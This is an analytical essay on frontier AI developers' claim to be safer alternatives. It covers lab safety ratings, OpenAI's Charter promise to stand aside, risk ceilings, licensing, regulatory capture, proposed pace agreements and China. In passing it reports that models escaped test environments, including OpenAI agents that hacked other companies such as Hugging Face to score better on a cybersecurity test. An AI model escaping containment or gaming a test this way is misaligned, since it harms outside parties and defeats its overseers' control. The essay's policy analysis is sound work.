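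Contact with METR became part of a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company announced on 9 October that it had fired them for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it.

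Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may use its secrecy rules legitimately, to punish leaks, or it may use them to get rid of critics. Either way, the three said they feared the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, evaluators will learn less from OpenAI's staff, and the company's record may look better as a result.

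Paid testing raises a milder form of the same worry, because an evaluator who depends on a company for income and access has a reason to be lenient. The Future of Life Institute found almost no truly independent review of any company's safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay some of the outsiders who test their models, and OpenAI disclosed that external testing of one model had finished only after OpenAI staff had been using it widely for some time.

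### How far apart are the developers?

The five developers differ most in their precautions. Anthropic comes first and xAI last in both sets of ratings. OpenAI is close behind Anthropic in one set and somewhat further behind in the other. Google DeepMind and Meta swap places depending on whether the raters count only written commitments. We can be fairly confident that xAI takes fewer precautions than Anthropic or OpenAI, because the ratings, xAI's missing reports and its conduct over Grok all suggest it.

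The tests of behaviour don't rank the companies in the same order. Grok did well in the simulation where Gemini did worst, o3 did better than the Claude models in some areas and worse in others, and models from one company often differed more than models from different companies. Meta's models appear in none of the cross-company tests described here, so its D+ is based almost entirely on documents, benchmarks and news reports. Nobody has yet tested the other four companies' latest models with the same access and enough runs to tell a real difference from luck.

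On outcomes, xAI looks worse than its American rivals for everyday harm, but the record still can't separate the five on catastrophe.

Openness can help or hurt a company in these comparisons. It raises grades because experts can credit only what they can see, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed partly because they had published so little. But it also exposes mistakes. The police criticised Anthropic for an incident that became public because Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's three escapes in 141,000 runs amount to about one in 47,000, and a rival that has never searched its records has no comparable figure. But reporting the escapes doesn't prove that Anthropic's models are safer, since a thorough search can reveal a real problem.

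None of these comparisons measures whether a developer displaces more dangerous rivals or how much it speeds them up. METR's estimate comes closest, and it suggests that Anthropic is accelerating its own progress. In the earlier example of a race with one winner, a newcomer needed nearly twice the incumbents' chance of building a superintelligence that stays under control. The index's closest equivalent to that chance is its grade for existential safety, which was a D+ for both Anthropic and OpenAI, the company Anthropic's founders left.

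## Can the argument be made to justify some developers and not others?

Nobody can yet show which developer is least likely to cause a catastrophe, so they can all keep claiming to be the safer alternative. But part of their argument is sound, because a careful developer lowers the total risk if it displaces a more dangerous one without making the others hurry. Several proposals would preserve that part of the argument while preventing most developers from relying on it.

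The table applies them to the five hypothetical developers whose true chances of causing a catastrophe ran from 1% for Ash to 5% for Elm.

| Proposal | Who could carry on | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A promise to stand aside | Only Ash, once it is close to success, if the others recognise this and keep their word | Each developer |
| A ceiling of 2.5% on any developer's risk | Ash and Birch | Whoever estimates the risk |
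| A licence | Those that can prove their case | An outside body |
| An agreement on pace | All five, but more slowly | The parties, or the governments that enforce it |

### A promise to stand aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI might become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

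This promise is close to the safest-only rule, under which a developer has to close if a safer one comes along. It goes further in one way, because it applies to a rival that is careful and ahead, even if that rival is no safer than OpenAI. It also reduces the number of competitors, which usually lowers the risk in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. The promise doesn't cover a reckless leader, so OpenAI could still compete with one, which is the situation the safer-alternative argument was meant for.

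The weakness in OpenAI's promise to stand aside for a qualifying rival is that OpenAI itself judges whether a rival qualifies, and it must do so when standing aside would cost its investors and staff the most. Even honest companies could fail to stand aside. Suppose two careful developers have both made the promise, and each has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. If each expects to finish first, neither will stand aside, and they will race each other despite having promised not to.

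OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the Charter's promise as a safeguard, along with the cap on investors' returns, in a structure meant to keep the company's incentives sound. OpenAI has since removed the cap and may have dropped the promise too. Altman's *Our principles* (2026), published in April, leaves it out. Altman expected only that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before proceeding. He committed to being open about when and why the company's principles change, but gave no reason for this omission. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. OpenAI kept the Charter on its website and didn't expressly withdraw the promise, but a rival would be unwise to count on its help.

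OpenAI may now fear a different danger. Altman's first principle is to resist the concentration of power, and he has written that nobody should hold the "ring of power". Someone who believes that has a reason not to help a single rival finish first, however careful that rival is.

No other frontier developer seems to have made a comparable promise since. Anthropic's Appendix A comes closest, but it commits the company at most to delaying and to matching its competitors' safeguards, not to giving up competing and helping one of them. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition depends on Anthropic's opinion of the technology, and a more careful rival's success would not trigger it. A developer could make a stronger promise by naming an outside judge and getting investors to accept the terms before they invest.

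### A ceiling that rivals cannot raise

A developer could instead promise to keep its risk below a fixed level, whatever anyone else does. Under a ceiling of 2.5%, Cedar would have to stop because its risk is 3%, although it is safer than Dogwood and Elm. If a sixth developer with a 10% risk appeared, Cedar would look better by comparison but would still have to stop. Founders would still need to show that their company was safer than its rivals, but they would also need to show that its risk was below the ceiling.

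Anthropic's promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, came close to such a ceiling, apart from its exception about rivals. The standards that Anthropic now recommends for the whole industry, but won't promise to meet alone, are strict. Under them, once AI can automate AI research, a developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its model wouldn't make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It should be able to argue the same about its own employees, including the chief executive.

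A careful company's restraint could leave the world less safe, as Anthropic feared when it dropped the promise. Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, a reckless one has a 10% chance, and the ceiling is 1%. If the careful developer keeps its word and closes, its rival takes over its customers and researchers, grows faster, and now has a 13% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk has risen from about 12% to 13%.

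This is a serious objection to a ceiling that only one company accepts. It is much weaker against a ceiling that governments impose on everyone, because the reckless developer would also have to stop.

Even under a universal ceiling, total risk could keep growing if the ceiling applied to each developer separately, because any number of companies could enter just below it. A limit on the total would prevent that. Suppose the law allows a total risk of 2% a year, and two incumbents with 1% each have used all of it. A newcomer with a 0.5% risk could enter only if the incumbents reduced their combined risk by the same amount or one of them left. Founders say their company will displace something more dangerous, and under this rule the displacement would have to happen before they started.

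But nobody can measure these risks to within half a percentage point. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", without saying how small. Regulators would probably have to set limits on things people can test, such as how long a model's safeguards hold out against skilled attackers, and accept a rough estimate of how those things relate to the chance of catastrophe.

### Taking the decision away from the developer

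Under a licensing system, a developer has to convince an outside body before it trains or releases a powerful model. Mandatory evaluation is weaker, because outsiders examine the model and report on it but the company still decides. A government power to block models is between the two in strength, because the company may go ahead unless officials stop it. The choice between these systems matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was in Anthropic's tests for biological weapons risks. Under licensing, an unclear result keeps a model off the market, but it would probably not be enough for officials to block one that needs no license.

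An outside examiner doesn't have to be very accurate to improve on the developers' own judgement. If the five hypothetical developers certify themselves, all five carry on. Suppose only Ash and Birch are safe enough, and an examiner has a 20% chance of misjudging each developer. On average, the examiner passes 1.6 of the two safe developers and 0.6 of the three unsafe ones. But Ash and Birch each have a 20% chance of being wrongly refused.

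Governments can already restrain the leading companies. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that year to comply with American export controls. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and offer the model in restricted tiers. These measures were improvised rather than part of a licensing system, but they held back two close rivals in the same year.

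In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed more regular checks. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

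Amodei's essay of 30 November outlined a law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists its main elements as risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should have authority to block training or releases. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that people should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves.

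So far the companies mostly regulate themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes firmer proposals, including Californian plans for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, and a revised bill in Congress that treats AI self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

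### Would the incumbents write the rules for themselves?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that a large laboratory selling a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of the requirements, but that the requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

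A fixed compliance cost would burden start-ups far more than Anthropic. If complying cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.3% of its revenue from the third quarter of 2026 alone, which was nearly $17 billion. The same cost would bankrupt most start-ups. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, also suggests a motive for supporting regulation, arguing that Anthropic can't afford for the industry's effective oligopoly to end unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast.

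Some people who want strict regulation share the suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that the man asking for the race to slow down is currently in the lead.

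A company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, so we can't tell from its motive whether the rule is good. Amodei is also asking for a power that officials could use against Anthropic. But regulatory capture would be especially harmful here, because licensing is supposed to admit the safest developers, and incumbents could design it to keep out a safer newcomer. A new company has no model to test, and Anthropic had none when it was founded. If established developers choose the tests, they will tend to choose ones they pass.

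Regulators could reduce the problem by giving newcomers provisional licences for small models, and by having standards set by people who don't work for a developer. They could also exempt small companies from most of the work, as Anthropic's policy recommends. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, since anyone can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

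In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, and he preferred product liability to a system of approvals as a way to discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability requires no gatekeeper that an industry could capture, and a start-up pays only if it does harm.

Liability works best for harms that a company can pay for. Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic, which investors valued at about $1.3 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November, could perhaps pay for that. No company could compensate for the deaths of a large part of humanity. Once the possible damage exceeds everything a company owns, making its models capable of even more damage doesn't increase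 what it expects to pay.

### A slower race by agreement

An agreement among developers could change how fast rivals move, which founders usually take as given. If all the leading developers slowed down together, a newcomer that ignored the agreement could no longer claim that the technology would have arrived at about the same time anyway.

In an open letter of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of rival companies asked for the means to make such an agreement. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text with 1,224 signatures, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop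 the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Signatories also gave their own reasons. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared AI that improves itself to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said people had to coordinate to survive. His colleague Alex Zhao brought up the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to score better on a cybersecurity test.

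In his September essay, Amodei turned the general request into a plan that started with outside evaluators. Next, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He was persuaded because AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically since about the summer, and because he thought a more capable swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could have done catastrophic damage. He still believed that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. But he argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

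*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes four laboratories that rarely agree endorsing a slower pace in nine hours. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction. On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with each laboratory proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control.

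Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. VandeHei and Allen overstated his position when they wrote that the companies were begging to be "slowed down or stopped".

### What Anthropic will do alone

Before it sold shares, Anthropic gave investors a cautious account of its intentions in a 335-page prospectus (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that the company would accept outside evaluators but would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, because it thought steps other than outside evaluation were worthless unless the whole industry took them. Anthropic wants a speed limit on self-improving AI, but Mowshowitz also found that the central business plan it presented to investors was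 to have AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if this failed.

A month later Anthropic did slow itself down a little. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next, and had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

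Anthropic's fourteen-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei recommends for everybody. An honest company that feared losing the race might wait that long on its own, but no longer. A company that mostly wanted a reputation for restraint might do the same, especially if its staff had plenty of security work to do anyway. The wait is therefore weak evidence about which kind of company Anthropic is.

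### Do the rivals mean it?

For years these companies justified continuing by pointing to one another. If each now sincerely prefers a slower race, much of the pressure comes from the lack of an agreement, not from any rival's determination to go on. That makes the baseline easier to change, because Fudenberg and Koh found that firms in this position can stop once each can see that the others have stopped.

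It also weakens the inevitability premise. A company can still say that its rivals will carry on unless there is an agreement. But that excuses building only while an agreement is out of reach, and the company has to show that it is seriously trying to get one.

The less flattering explanation is that the joint request requires no sacrifice. A careless company can ask for a slowdown as easily as a careful one if it doubts that the slowdown will happen, and there was good reason to doubt it. After the September calls, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described political intransigence in Washington, and Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the alarm was "becoming a panic". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic, and by early December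 there was still no new law.

The companies could make their request more believable by signing a contract that takes effect only when all of them have signed. Each would promise, for instance, to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next. A company that signed would lose nothing if the others refused, and one that refused would face pressure to explain why. Everyone could see who had signed, so the promise would not depend on what a company believes about its rivals, as Appendix A does. Amodei has warned that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, so the companies may first need permission, which they could request publicly.

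The companies' request for limits on all developers may also soon have greater consequences for them. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton reports that their leaders have joined calls for a law on AI, though the White House may resist. If the companies then lobby against strict limits that would bind all of them, people will have good reason to think they never wanted to slow down. If they support such limits, that would be much better evidence of sincerity than anything they said in 2026.

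OpenAI's pauses in 2026 and Anthropic's six-week delay show that the leading developers will sometimes stop briefly, which makes the cynical explanation a little less likely. But OpenAI stopped after its own agents had escaped, and neither company stopped long enough to lose its competitive position.

### Those who stay outside

Suppose the American developers sign such an agreement and keep to it, while Chinese developers, about eight months behind by Ostrovsky's estimate, don't join. If the Americans halve their speed while the Chinese continue at full speed, the Chinese catch up after 16 months, at a level the Americans would otherwise have reached after eight, so the agreement delays that level by eight months. If the Americans stop completely, the Chinese catch up after eight months, which again limits the delay to eight months. An agreement that leaves out a determined competitor can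 therefore delay the technology by no more than the signatories' lead, and Amodei hopes for a year or two.

But the lead might grow. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China and that the gap was widening. Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips for this reason. A policy designed to keep China behind, however, gives its government less reason to trust an agreement, so extending the lead may make the United States more dependent on keeping it.

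China doesn't have to remain an outsider. Amodei welcomed a new hotline between the US and Chinese governments for reporting AI incidents. IFP, a policy research organisation, recommends that Washington use its talks with Beijing to prepare ways to verify that each side keeps its promises. Both governments would have to accept intrusive checks for the promises to mean much.

If four laboratories agreed to slow down, investors might also back a fifth that didn't. Its founders could say that China would build the technology anyway and that they were more careful than China. A private agreement among the four couldn't stop them, but a law could bind every developer in the country, including future ones. American law doesn't bind developers in Beijing, though, and as long as a Chinese competitor is close behind, the four can cite it as their own reason to leave the agreement.
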